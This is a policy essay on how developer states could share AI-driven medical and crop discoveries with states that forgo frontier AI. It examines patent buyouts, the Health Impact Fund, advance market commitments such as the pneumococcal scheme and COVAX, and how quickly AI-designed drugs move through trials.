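AI helps most in the early stages of crop development. Models can predict the effects of a genetic change, suggest which gene to use, and identify promising seedlings before they mature. They might have found the maize gene for Golden Rice sooner. If that step had taken one year instead of four, and nothing else had changed, the Philippines would have approved the rice in 2018. A model might also have predicted that the inserted DNA in the first event would disrupt growth, which could have saved several more years. But breeders must still grow the crop through real seasons to measure its yield.

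AI may also help breeders avoid the rules for engineered crops by finding small changes to a plant's own genes that produce the desired trait. In May 2026 Kenya's regulator decided that a banana edited to resist bacterial wilt was not a genetically modified organism because it contained no foreign DNA, according to CGIAR's *Kenya Clears Path for Field Trials of Gene-Edited Banana* (2026). The Philippines had approved five gene-edited crops by December 2025. The European Parliament voted in June 2026 to ease EU rules for many edited plants, according to Dnews' *Η Σλοβακία δείχνει τον δρόμο για τα μεταλλαγμένα*, though Slovakia has asked the EU's top court to block the change.

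Lawsuits can delay edited crops too. England's High Court found that ministers had acted unlawfully when they introduced light rules for these crops, after officials misadvised a minister about his powers, according to The Ecologist's *Gene editing regulations ruled unlawful*. Breeders may also need licences for the editing tools, since a few institutions hold many of the patents on using those tools in plants.

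The more original an AI-designed crop is, the longer its safety review could take. Safety assessors compare an engineered crop with its ordinary counterpart and look at what is already known about the added protein. The insect-killing proteins in TELA maize come from a soil bacterium that farmers have sprayed on crops for decades. A new protein designed by AI would have no such history, so regulators would probably want more tests.

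A developer state could pay for the work that AI does not speed up. It could fund safety tests, give the full results to every forgoing state's regulator, and pay local institutes to breed the trait into varieties that farmers already grow. It could not promise that regulators would approve a crop, and a forgoing state that refused an engineered crop should be able to claim conventional or gene-edited varieties instead. The licence should also cover replacement genes, because pests evolve resistance. Stem borers in South Africa became resistant to the protein in the country's first insect-resistant maize within about ten years.

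## Buying out patents and paying prizes

If a developer state doesn't hold the rights to a discovery, it can buy them. In a patent buyout, a government pays the owner for the patent and then lets others use the invention freely. The hard part is setting the price, because the owner knows far more about the invention than the government does.

In 1839, France bought Louis Daguerre's photographic process for annual pensions of 6,000 francs to him and 4,000 to his partner (Kremer 1998, *Patent Buyouts*). Anyone could then use it except in England, where France left Daguerre's patent in force. Photographers elsewhere quickly adopted the process and improved it. A developer state could likewise buy out a patent but leave it in force in countries that had not signed an AI agreement.

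Eli Whitney had a worse experience after selling South Carolina the rights to his cotton gin for $50,000 in 1802. The state stopped paying the next year, sued to recover what it had already paid and had him arrested, before its legislature relented in 1804. Kremer concludes that governments are more likely to cheat inventors than to overpay for useless inventions. He would therefore let owners refuse to sell, and let other companies reveal what a patent is worth.

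### Kremer's auction

His mechanism has five steps:

1. The owner asks for a buyout and pays the cost of running an auction.
2. Other companies submit sealed bids for the patent.
3. The government uses the bids to estimate what the patent is worth to a private owner, multiplies that by a fixed markup, and offers the owner the result.
4. The owner accepts, or refuses and keeps the patent.
5. If the owner accepts, the government holds a lottery. Most patents become free for everyone to use, but a few go to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid.

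Without the lottery, companies could bid any amount at no cost. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so a company that bids less than it thinks the patent is worth risks losing the patent without lowering the price it would pay.

The markup exists because an invention is usually worth more to society than to its owner. Some patients would have paid more than the price, others go without because of it, and other researchers learn from the work. Kremer uses studies of the returns to research to estimate that the value to society is at least twice the private value, so he suggests a markup of at least two.

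Suppose the owner of the tuberculosis drug asks for a buyout, and the top three bids are $100 million, $90 million and $80 million. If the government takes the highest bid as the private value, it doubles that and offers $200 million. Kremer prefers to use the third-highest bid, because a single reckless bidder has little effect on it. If the highest bid is typically 1.25 times the third-highest, the government multiplies $80 million by 1.25, doubles the result and again offers $200 million.

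Suppose also that the lottery sends one patent in ten to the highest bidder. Nine times out of ten, the government spends $200 million and the drug becomes free to copy. Otherwise the government recovers $90 million from the bidder, so its net cost is $110 million. The average cost per patent is $191 million.

The lottery is awkward for a treaty because, one time in ten, a private company would own the patent and the forgoing states would still have no right to the drug. The developer state could reserve their rights before the auction, but bidders would then value only the remaining markets, and their bids would no longer reflect what the forgoing states' rights were worth. Compensating the forgoing states for each patent sold to a private company would be simpler.

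### Inside information, substitutes and collusion

An owner who knows that a drug has a hidden flaw will be eager to sell it. Bidders expect this and bid less, which makes owners of good drugs less willing to sell. Suppose bidders know only that a patent is worth between $50 million and $150 million, with every value equally likely, while the owner knows the exact figure. If the government offered no markup, the owner would accept a bid of $100 million only if the patent was worth less than that. Bidders would therefore keep lowering their bids until they reached $50 million, and the owner would not sell. With a markup of two, the government pays twice the bid, so bidders can safely bid $100 million because every owner would accept $200 million. Kremer admits that this result depends on every value being equally likely, but he expects a markup to reduce the problem in most cases.

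Buyouts can also reduce the value of competing drugs. If the government makes one antidepressant free to copy, the patent on a similar one is worth less, and companies that expect this will invest less in research. Kremer proposes letting the owner of the older drug enter it in the same lottery as the new one. The government would then either make both drugs free to copy or sell both patents. AI might make the problem worse by helping rivals find substitutes quickly, which would reduce bids for the original.

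Kremer considers collusion perhaps the chief problem. In the example above, the drug's owner could bribe the three top bidders to raise their bids by $50 million each. The third-highest bid would rise to $130 million and the government's offer to $325 million, so the owner would gain $125 million. The highest bidder would have a one-in-ten chance of having to pay $140 million for a patent worth $100 million, an expected loss of $4 million, so the owner's gain would leave plenty of money for bribes.

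He suggests requiring deposits, forbidding owners to buy their patents back, and sometimes forcing a suspicious bidder to buy at its own bid. The government could also cap its offer at a multiple of the drug's annual sales, but it would have to wait several years for the sales figures, and so would forgoing states.

The auction needs several companies able to make the product, so Kremer recommends it for medicines that are easy to manufacture. It would suit a pill much better than an antibody or a crop gene that only two or three seed companies could use. Even for a pill, the state would have to buy the later patents and permission to use the trial data, as well as the patent on the molecule. Kremer proposed a small test of the auction, perhaps run by a foundation, but no government is known to have adopted it.

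### The Health Impact Fund

*The Health Impact Fund* (Hollis and Pogge, 2008) proposes paying companies for the health their medicines produce, so governments would not have to guess a medicine's value in advance. A company could register a new drug with an international fund and sell it everywhere at roughly the cost of making and distributing it. In return, the fund would pay the company every year for ten years. After that, generic makers could copy the drug without paying royalties.

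The payment is S × F, where F is the amount the fund pays out that year and S is the drug's share of the total health gain from all registered drugs. Hollis and Pogge measure the gain in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. They compare patients' health with what it would have been on the treatments available two years before the drug arrived.

Suppose F is $6 billion, the tuberculosis drug adds 2 million QALYs in a year, and all registered drugs together add 20 million. The drug's owner receives a tenth of the fund, or $600 million, which is $300 per QALY. If other companies then register drugs that add another 10 million QALYs, the owner's share falls to a fifteenth, or $400 million, which is $200 per QALY. Companies would register more drugs when the payment per QALY was high and fewer when it was low. Hollis and Pogge argue that this adjustment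 protects governments from overpaying.

They expected $6 billion a year to support about 20 medicines at a time, or about $300 million a year for each. A company selling a successful Alzheimer's drug could earn far more than that in rich countries, so it would probably not register the drug with the fund. The fund would mostly attract drugs for diseases of the poor, at least at first. That would help Malawi, but Norway would still pay full price for most of the drugs it uses.

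### Measuring health and finding the money

Fukuda-Parr and Ariana (2011), in *Health Impact Fund*, objected that it is much harder to isolate a drug's effect from everything else that is changing than the proposal suggests. If malaria deaths fall in a district that has received both a new drug and new bed nets, assessors have to decide how much of the fall each one caused. At $300 per QALY, an error of 100,000 QALYs would be worth about $30 million, so companies would have good reason to contest the figures. KEI's *HIF proposes $600 million annual budget to evaluate health impacts* notes that the planned cost of assessment was more than ten times the budget of NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments are worth buying.

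Hollis and Pogge reply that the alternative is to reward companies "on the basis of ignorance". Insurers already judge whether drugs are worth their price, often from trial data alone, while the fund would study how patients actually used them. This is a good defence of trying to measure health gains, but it doesn't show that the estimates would be accurate enough to divide billions of dollars among rival companies.

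Fukuda-Parr and Ariana also feared that the poorest patients might be overlooked. In Intellectual Property Watch's *A Response From The Authors Of The Health Impact Fund* (2011), Thomas Pogge and Jake Hirsch-Allen answered that the fund would value a year of health equally for rich and poor. They accepted that reaching a remote village might cost a company more than it earned there, and expected health ministries or charities to cover the difference.

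KEI's *The Health Impact Fund and product monopolies* criticised the proposal for leaving supply in one company's hands instead of licensing generic makers from the start. Pogge and Hirsch-Allen would have the owner hold a worldwide tender, perhaps giving two-thirds of production to the lowest bidder and the rest to the next. They argued that this would make production cheaper and sales easier to count. Such a tender would do little for a forgoing state that wanted to build its own drug industry.

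Hollis and Pogge conceded that securing long-term funding was as serious a challenge as measurement. A company has to invest years before it receives its first payment, so they wanted governments to commit funding at least twelve years ahead. If countries with a third of the world's income joined, each would pay 0.03 per cent of its national income.

Governments have not made that commitment, and the fund's supporters have since promoted a smaller trial. The Health Impact Fund (2016) was already proposing a "miniHIF". Incentives for Global Health's *Health Impact Fund Pilot Proposal* (2021) asked for $60 million to $200 million, which companies would share according to the health gains they achieved over about three years by supplying existing patented medicines to poorer countries. Payments might be capped at $2,000 per QALY. The Health Impact Fund website now proposes a five-year pilot.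 A trial with existing medicines would test how well health gains can be measured, but not whether companies would develop new drugs in the hope of a reward.

### Australia's hepatitis C deal

Governments have made more use of lump-sum payments, which buy a supply of medicine and leave the patent with the company. New pills for hepatitis C cure more than 95 per cent of patients but were extremely expensive when they appeared. Australia agreed to pay several manufacturers a fixed total for as many courses as it needed between March 2016 and February 2021. Treating another patient therefore added nothing to the drug bill, which gave the health service a strong reason to find more patients.

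aidsmap's *Australia shows an alternative to rationing hepatitis C treatment* reported at the start that the deal would cost A$1 billion for 62,000 patients, or A$16,129 each. Health Policy Watch's *Netflix pricing model eases Australians access to expensive hepatitis C drugs* describes a 2019 study led by Suerie Moon, who also audited rich countries' technology-transfer reports. It estimated a price of about US$7,352 a patient, compared with about US$55,000 under Australia's usual arrangements. But as slides by Dore (2019) show, the lower figure assumed that 104,223 people would be treated. With 71,372 patients, the price would have been US$10,736.

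Fewer people started treatment than the study projected. In *Assessment of the cost-effectiveness of Australia's risk-sharing agreement for direct-acting antiviral treatments*, Scott, Palmer and colleagues (2021) found that the annual number fell from 32,650 in 2016 to 11,580 in 2019. The people easiest to reach had been treated first, and finding the rest required more testing. Scott and colleagues put the total cost at A$1.2 billion and the price at about A$13,190 a course, which was still a large discount.

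Their model predicts that the expansion of treatment will prevent about 8,500 deaths by 2030, compared with a scenario in which Australia kept treating only 3,500 people a year. Australia would probably have treated more than that under an ordinary price deal, so the figure overstates the effect of the lump sum.

### England's payments for antibiotics

Doctors keep new antibiotics in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to them, so a valuable drug may sell little. In July 2022 England's National Health Service began paying a fixed £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, Shionogi's cefiderocol and Pfizer's ceftazidime–avibactam, however much its hospitals used. The pilot could cost £200 million over ten years. In 2024 the government opened a permanent scheme across the UK, with annual payments of £5 million to £20 million depending on a drug's value.

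The payments have removed the companies' incentive to sell more antibiotics than patients need, but it is too early to tell whether they have led to new antibiotics. Assuming Britain makes up 3 per cent of the world market, a company would earn about £330 million a year if every other country paid in proportion to Britain's £10 million. Few do, so the British payments alone give companies little reason to start a research programme.

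### Which payment suits a treaty

| | Patent buyout | Health Impact Fund | Lump-sum supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the state pays | Once, usually before it knows how many patients will benefit | Every year for ten years, after assessors measure the gain | Fixed instalments during the contract |
| Who loses if few patients use the drug | The state | The company | The state |
| What forgoing states receive | Lasting freedom to make the drug | The drug at cost, then free licences | The drug until the contract ends |

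A buyout would give forgoing states the most lasting benefit because, like publication, it is hard to reverse. A lump-sum deal would be the quickest, since the company already has a factory and regulatory approval. The fund would waste the least money on disappointing drugs, but forgoing states would have to wait for governments to create it.

As with a licence, a rich state would mainly save money. If a company expected to sell $40 million of a cancer drug in Norway each year, it might supply every Norwegian patient in return for about that much from the developer state. Norway would gain little more than the $40 million it saved, and might prefer to receive cash.

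### Paying for many discoveries at once

If AI made drug discovery much cheaper, patent buyouts would not necessarily become cheaper, because an auction measures the profits a company could earn from a monopoly, not what it spent on research. A molecule that cost $1 million to find and $100 million to test could still attract bids of $1 billion, and a buyer offering twice the bid would pay $2 billion. Ten such drugs a year would cost $20 billion.

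*Rewarding Sequential Innovators* (Llobet, Hopenhayn and Mitchell, 2000) models a system in which an inventor commits at the outset to a maximum price at which later innovators can buy the rights, and pays a larger fee for a higher maximum. Similarly, when a developer state first supports research on a drug, it could reserve the right to buy the drug at a set price. It would then know the most it might have to pay, though companies might avoid this condition as they avoid access clauses.

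The Health Impact Fund limits government spending by paying out a fixed total each year. If companies registered 100 drugs instead of 20, the average annual payment per drug would fall from $300 million to $60 million. Companies would then stop registering, and new drugs would again be sold at high prices. Hollis and Pogge would let the fund grow automatically if the payment per QALY fell below an agreed minimum, provided the governments funding it accepted this.

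The United States has a national income of roughly $30 trillion, so it could finance the original fund alone with 0.03 per cent of that, about $9 billion a year. But governments may be unwilling to pay. *An IDA Health Window* (Baker, 2026) reports cuts of more than 20 per cent to the budgets of Gavi and the Global Fund. If developer states took the money for an AI agreement from the aid budgets that support these two funds, Malawi could gain a new tuberculosis drug but lose some of the older medicines it already receives.

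A levy on frontier AI companies would avoid that, and would raise more as those companies earned more. But the companies might profit from AI long before it produced many medicines, or the medicines might arrive in a year when profits fell. Developer states would need to save some of the levy in good years and guarantee the payments in bad ones. They would also need to agree in advance with forgoing states on which drugs to buy first. Otherwise a developer state could meet its spending target by buying the patents its companies were most willing to sell.

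## Committing to buy products before they exist

Buyouts and prizes reward a company for an invention, but a forgoing state may care more about receiving a vaccine than about who owns it. In an advance market commitment (AMC), governments or charities make a binding promise to buy or subsidise a future product if it meets a set standard. Kremer, who had designed the buyout auction, proposed this with the economist Rachel Glennerster in 2004 for diseases that mainly affect poor countries, such as malaria.

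### Why companies fear the buyer

Suppose a company is considering a tuberculosis vaccine for poor countries. Each dose will need $1 of factory capacity, which the company has to build first, and $1 of materials and labour, so it has to charge at least $2 to cover its costs. Once the factory exists, the company would rather sell at $1.10 than leave it idle, and a large buyer who knows this can force the price down. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and a company that foresees it builds a smaller factory or none.

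Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, modelled how much capacity a company builds when it bargains with the buyer after spending its money. The company gets a share β of the gain from each sale, which is the dose's value to the buyer minus its running cost c. If capacity costs κ per dose, the company builds only for doses that the buyer values at c + κ/β or more. When c and κ are both $1 and the gain is split evenly, that threshold is $3. A dose worth $2.50 to the buyer would cost only $2 in total, but the company won't build capacity for it, because its half of the $1.50 gain doesn't cover the $1 of capacity.

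Money that donors set aside beforehand can give a company a reason to invest, but only if the donors can't take it back. In the model, the company has no reason to invest if donors could spend the fund on something else. Letting the company sue if they do restores the incentive.

A large fund does not by itself give a company reason to build a large factory. Suppose donors put $300 million in an account and pay a single manufacturer $3 a dose until the money runs out. The company would collect it all in two years if it made 50 million doses a year, and in ten years if it made 10 million. If the account earns interest, the company has no reason to prefer the larger factory. Kremer and colleagues therefore recommend tying each company's share of the fund to the quantity it commits to supply.

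### The pneumococcal terms

The first AMC targeted pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and was killing more than 700,000 young children a year. In 2007 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. The vaccine buyer Gavi launched the scheme in 2009. Gavi's *How the pneumococcal AMC works* sets out the terms:

- A target product profile described the vaccine that donors would pay for, including the strains it had to cover. An independent committee decided whether each product met it.
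- Manufacturers committed for ten years to supply part of a target of 200 million doses a year, at no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi paid this price, with a contribution from the recipient government.
- Each manufacturer earned a share of the $1.5 billion in proportion to its commitment, as an extra $3.50 on roughly its first fifth of doses.
- The World Bank held the donors' payments and passed them to Gavi, under an agreement that the two signed in June 2009.

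A company that committed to supply 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the target, would earn a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. At $3.50 a dose, that would top up the price of about 107 million doses.

| | Doses | Price per dose | Company receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the top-up | 107 million | $7.00 | $750 million |
| At the capped price | 393 million | $3.50 | $1,375 million |
| Ten-year total | 500 million | $4.25 on average | $2,125 million |

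The fund has enough money to top up the price of about 429 million doses, which would cover 143 million children at three doses each. It could support contracts for two billion doses over ten years, but Gavi and the recipient countries would have to pay another $7 billion for those doses at the capped price. A developer state that budgeted only for the fund would leave out more than four-fifths of the total cost.

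### What the commitment achieved

GSK and Pfizer each agreed in 2010 to supply 30 million doses of pneumococcal vaccine a year under an advance market commitment. Market Bookshelf's *Advanced Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* reports that by 2014 the two companies had contracts for 1.46 billion doses through 2024 and for $1.095 billion of the commitment's fund. The Serum Institute of India joined the commitment in June 2020 at $2 a dose, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower-income countries* (2020).

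The independent evaluation in Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021) found that annual supply of pneumococcal conjugate vaccine rose from 3 million doses in 2010 to 150 million in 2017. Supplies were short for the first three or four years, and some countries had to postpone their programmes.

The evaluators estimated that the vaccine saved 752,000 lives in its first 11 years in the 73 countries that Gavi supported. They estimated that it would have saved 346,000 if it had spread only as fast as the vaccine against Hib, another cause of pneumonia and meningitis, and 288,000 at the pace of the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC.

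The AMC probably accounts for only part of the difference of 400,000 to 460,000 lives. Gavi had decided in 2006 to support the vaccine anyway. Donors chose it partly because the disease killed so many children, and those deaths would also have made health ministries keen to adopt it. GSK and Pfizer spent about $500 million expanding production, but had planned at least some of that before the launch. The evaluators call the comparison very imperfect.

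They also found that Gavi and UNICEF, which ran the tenders, had persistently overestimated demand. Manufacturers had to pay to store unsold vaccine and stopped trusting the forecasts. An AMC is meant to give companies confidence in future orders, and a developer state could weaken that confidence by exaggerating how many doses forgoing states would want.

### Too close to market, and too expensive?

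The MSF Access Campaign objected that Pfizer and GSK received most of the subsidy even though their vaccines were about to reach the market when the scheme began. The evaluation supports the point about timing, since it found no evidence that the AMC had sped up the development of new vaccines. The Serum Institute's product arrived five years later than planned.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who had advised on the design of the scheme, reply that an AMC for a nearly finished vaccine is meant to expand production, not research. They agree that a more distant target might do more good, but say politicians prefer projects that succeed while they are still in office.

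The other complaint was about price. MSF Access Campaign (2020) argued that the designers had set the $3.50 ceiling without enough information about manufacturing costs, and that Pfizer and GSK had cut their prices by only about 15 per cent in a decade.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, argue that the relevant figure is the lowest price a company will accept. This may be well above its manufacturing cost, because the company also has to pay for the factory and may fear that richer countries will demand the same price. Offering too little is also a worse mistake than offering too much, because children then go without the vaccine. If the money saved by paying $2 instead of $3.50 would buy a year of healthy life elsewhere for $1,638, they calculate that the lower offer is worth making only if the risk that companies refuse it is below 1.5 per cent.

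That threshold depends heavily on what else the money could buy. If another programme could provide a healthy year for $150, donors could accept a 25 per cent risk of refusal. Such a programme is plausible, since Kremer and colleagues put the cost of the pneumococcal vaccine at $83 per healthy year. They also concede that at least one of the companies would probably have taken part for less. MSF was therefore probably right that donors overpaid, although nobody in 2009 could have known by how much.

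### COVAX in 2021

COVAX aimed to supply poorer countries with COVID-19 vaccines at the same time as richer ones, according to 3ie's *Study of the COVAX Facility and Advance Market Commitment*. Donors paid for vaccines for 92 lower-income economies through a fund also called an advance market commitment. The pneumococcal scheme offered the same terms to any qualifying manufacturer, but Gavi negotiated a separate COVAX deal with each company.

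By September 2020, while COVAX was still raising money, rich countries with about an eighth of the world's people had reserved roughly half of the doses that five leading developers expected to make. COVAX depended on the Serum Institute of India for most of its early supply, and when infections surged in India in March 2021, the Indian government halted most vaccine exports. The institute's shipments to COVAX did not resume until late November.

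| Date | Planned or forecast | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| End of May 2021 | 237 million | About 75 million |
| January 2022 | 2 billion | About 1 billion by mid-month |
| End of March 2022 | 1.8 billion to lower-income economies | About 1.4 billion to all participants |

The two later forecasts date from June 2021, when COVAX already knew about the Indian export halt, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Gavi Board strengthens commitment to reaching the most vulnerable through routine immunisation* (2021). Many of the delivered doses were donations from richer countries rather than COVAX purchases. Kettler (2023), in *Lessons from COVID-19 vaccine introduction*, still credits the scheme with preventing 2.7 million deaths by the end of 2022.

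Participants could not enforce a forecast. The forecast in Nguyen's *COVAX Facility* (2021) counted deals still under negotiation and vaccines still in trials. Even governments that paid for their own vaccines had a weak position on price. One participant's contract, published by the Health Justice Initiative (2024), defined the price as whatever the manufacturer told Gavi it was, and treated the manufacturer's statement as conclusive.

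### Paying for vaccines made in Africa

The export halt strengthened the case for making vaccines in more places, and Gavi's $1.2 billion accelerator supports manufacturing in Africa. Under Gavi's *Amended AVMA Key Terms* (2025), a company receives one payment when its vaccine passes WHO prequalification and another for each dose it delivers under a UNICEF tender. Priority vaccines include those against cholera, malaria, measles and yellow fever. A factory that only fills vials can qualify if the company holding the WHO prequalification controls the factory.

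Unlike the pneumococcal fund, the accelerator does not reserve a share of the market, so a company has to win an ordinary tender to receive the extra payment. The payment helps it bid lower. If an African factory needs $3 a dose and an Indian competitor bids $2.60, a payment of 50 cents a dose would let the African factory bid $2.50 and win. With a payment of 30 cents, it could bid only $2.70, so it would lose the tender and earn nothing.

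The accelerator's first payment was due only in late 2026, so it has no record of deliveries to judge yet. A developer state that wanted factories in forgoing states could copy the payments, but it would also have to guarantee some orders.

### A claim to doses

An AI agreement could promise Malawi doses of a tuberculosis vaccine instead of a licence to make it. Malawi would then need no factory or know-how, but it would need an enforceable right to the doses. UNICEF, rather than the recipient countries, signed the pneumococcal vaccine supply agreements with the manufacturers. An AI agreement should make each forgoing state a party to the supply contract, or name it as a beneficiary entitled to sue, and keep the purchase money in an account that the developer state can't empty.

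The contract should specify Malawi's place in the queue as well as its number of doses. Suppose a factory makes 10 million doses a month, and rich countries have ordered 100 million before Malawi orders 2 million. If the company fills orders in sequence, Malawi waits until the eleventh month. If it shares each month's output in proportion to the orders, Malawi receives about 196,000 doses in the first month, enough to start with its health workers. The rich countries would get their last doses about six days later than if their orders were filled first.

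Cash is a poor remedy during a shortage, because nobody has vaccine to sell. The developer state should have to replace late doses from its own stocks. It should also promise not to block exports. A contract with a company doesn't bind the government of the country where the factory is, and World Trade Organization rules allow temporary export bans to relieve critical shortages. A second factory in another country would protect Malawi if a government broke that promise.

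Priority delivery may be worth more to a rich state that forgoes frontier AI than a licence or a discount. Canada had ordered several times as many COVID-19 doses as it needed, but with no domestic factory making them, it faced delays in early 2021 and drew some doses from COVAX. Norway could pay for an AI-designed vaccine in a pandemic, but it might not get the vaccine early without a guarantee.

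A claim to doses has drawbacks compared with a licence, because it ends when the contract does and gives the forgoing state's own industry nothing to make.

### Describing a product nobody has seen

The designers of the pneumococcal AMC could specify strains because suitable vaccines were already in late trials. For a product that an AI system might discover in 2032, the target has to describe what the product does for patients. A tuberculosis target might require a vaccine that prevents at least half of lung disease cases in adults for five years, works in people with HIV, and keeps in an ordinary refrigerator. Donors could pay $5 a dose for meeting that standard and $8 for preventing 80 per cent of cases. The contract should let the committee relax the standard but never tighten it, because tightening it would expose companies to the hold-up problem again.

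A product can meet every written requirement and still be useless if, for example, it causes a fever that puts parents off. Kremer and colleagues would therefore have donors pay the subsidy only when a country chooses to buy the vaccine and contributes a little of the price. But the contribution can deter poor countries from buying a good vaccine. The economists estimate that an increase in vaccinations of less than 5 per cent would have been enough to justify dropping the 20-cent pneumococcal payment. Requiring Malawi only to place an order might be a sufficient test of whether the vaccine is useful.

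Companies will lobby for targets that suit their own products and exclude those of rivals. Kremer and colleagues suggest having several groups design AMCs for different products and compete for the money. They also suggest combining distant targets with some that can produce results quickly. An example of the quicker kind is a purchasing deal in November 2025 that lowered the future price of an existing malaria vaccine. According to UNICEF USA's *Gavi and UNICEF announce equitable pricing deal for malaria vaccine* (2025), the savings are expected to help buy 30 million more doses by 2030.

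Even a well-written target covers only needs that somebody thought to list. If an AI system found a cure for a disease not on the list, forgoing states would have no claim to it. Developer states could add a general right to order any new medicine that their regulators approve, at production cost plus a fixed margin, up to a yearly spending limit. As with licences, covering rich forgoing states would cost much more.

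## Giving up AI now for discoveries later

A state that signs an AI agreement gives up its frontier AI programme immediately, but it receives a new medicine only after somebody has discovered it, tested it in people, won a regulator's approval and started production. That usually takes more than ten years, and most candidate drugs fail on the way. Crops can take just as long. Nigeria's engineered maize, for example, took sixteen years to reach farmers.

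### From an idea to an approved drug

Companies test a new drug in three phases. Phase I checks its safety, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase II tests whether it seems to work in a modest number of patients, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, followed thousands of drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 and published averages for each phase. The first row of the table comes from *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, an article on companies that use AI to find drugs.

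| Stage | Usual length | Share that move on | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a candidate | 3–5 years | – | About 18 months in the best-known case |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 52% | More candidates pass |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 29% | No clear change |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 58% | Too few results to tell |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% | No clear change |

Multiplying the four rates gives the share of drugs entering trials that reach the market, about 8 per cent. For cancer drugs the figure is below 5 per cent, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. Trials and review take 10.5 years on average in BIO's data. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a median of 8.3 years for the clinical stage, and a few very slow programmes may explain why the average is higher.

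AI has mainly shortened the search for a drug candidate. Cutting that search from 3–5 years to 18 months saves 1.5 to 3.5 years, or 11 to 23 per cent of the whole process. This may overstate the saving. Insilico Medicine, the company behind the 18-month case, had earlier designed compounds against a different protein very quickly, but *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that critics faulted that project's timeline for leaving out the work of developing the model.

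If the tuberculosis molecule from 2027 entered trials in 2028, regulators might approve it between 2036 and 2039. Generic makers have taken from 16 months (lenacapavir) to about three years (dolutegravir) to follow, so patients in Malawi might first receive it around 2040. The real search for such a drug is at an earlier stage. In October 2026, pharmaphorum's *AI in drug discovery and development* reported that the Gates Foundation was funding DaltonTx, a London start-up, to use AI to look for chemical starting points for tuberculosis drugs.

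### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted 75 drugs and vaccines from AI-focused companies that had entered trials since 2015. According to the summary of their results in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, 21 of 24 succeeded in Phase I, about 87 per cent, which is far better than usual. In Phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded. With only ten drugs, the true Phase II rate could plausibly be between 12 and 74 per cent, so we can't tell from these trials whether AI makes a drug more likely to work.

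The Phase I result may also be weaker evidence for AI than it seems. Andreas Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, point out that most AI programmes have worked on diseases and chemistry that scientists already understood, where safety problems are less likely. A safe drug against a familiar target can still fail to help patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* concludes that AI-designed compounds have moved through trials at much the same rate as others.

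| Drug | Disease | Trial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Phase II, 259 patients | Severity fell by at least three-quarters in about two-thirds of patients on the higher doses, against 6% on placebo |
| Rentosertib | Lung fibrosis | Phase II, 71 patients | Lung capacity rose at the highest dose and fell on placebo |
| REC-994 | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Phase II, 62 patients | Safe, but longer follow-up showed no benefit; dropped in 2025 |
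| BEN-2293 | Eczema | Phase II, 91 patients | No better than placebo; its maker dropped it in 2023 |
| VRG50635 | Motor neurone disease | Early-stage | Did not progress |
| DSP-1181 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Phase I | Safe, but dropped |

Zasocitinib has the strongest results. Its owner, Takeda, reported in December 2025 that the drug had also succeeded in Phase III. But the software that found it mainly simulates the physics of molecules and uses machine learning as an aid, so people disagree about whether zasocitinib is an AI drug. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes VRG50635 as one of several high-profile setbacks. DSP-1181 shows that companies also drop drugs for reasons other than safety, including competition and their own business plans.

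Rentosertib is the most advanced drug whose target and structure both came from AI. Insilico tested its safety in 78 healthy volunteers, according to the company's paper *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, and ran a second Phase I trial in China. It then gave 71 Chinese patients either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, on top of their usual medicines. The amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. Doctors regard a change of about 80 millilitres as the smallest that matters to patients.

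Each group had only about 18 people, and the margins of error for the two averages overlapped. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver damage and diarrhoea among the rare side effects. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the trial's investigators called for larger and longer studies.

Phase III began in September 2026. Insilico Medicine (2026) plans to treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks and measure how fast their lung capacity declines. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years "under favorable conditions", which would mean late 2029 at the earliest. Insilico first gave the drug to people around the end of 2021, so the clinical stage would last about eight years, close to the usual median. Regulators outside China may then ask for trials in their own countries.

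AI has increased the number of drug candidates. Insilico says it nominated nine in 2026 by late August, a company record. Each still needs patients, hospitals and years of trials.

### Amodei's five to ten years

Amodei guessed that half of AI's health benefits would take five to ten years to reach the poorest countries, counting from the arrival of powerful AI. By powerful AI he meant systems that are better than Nobel laureates in most fields and can run a research project from start to finish. Today's AI-designed drugs came from much weaker tools, so their record doesn't refute his guess.

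He argues that trials are slow largely because they have to measure the effects of drugs that barely work, and that a drug that works very well gets through faster. This has a statistical basis, since the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect. If 1,000 patients are enough to detect a given benefit, about 250 are enough to detect one twice as large. He also expects AI to improve laboratory models, so that fewer drugs fail in people. He cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in about nine months, as an example of speed, and thinks a drug could take roughly a year from start to finish.

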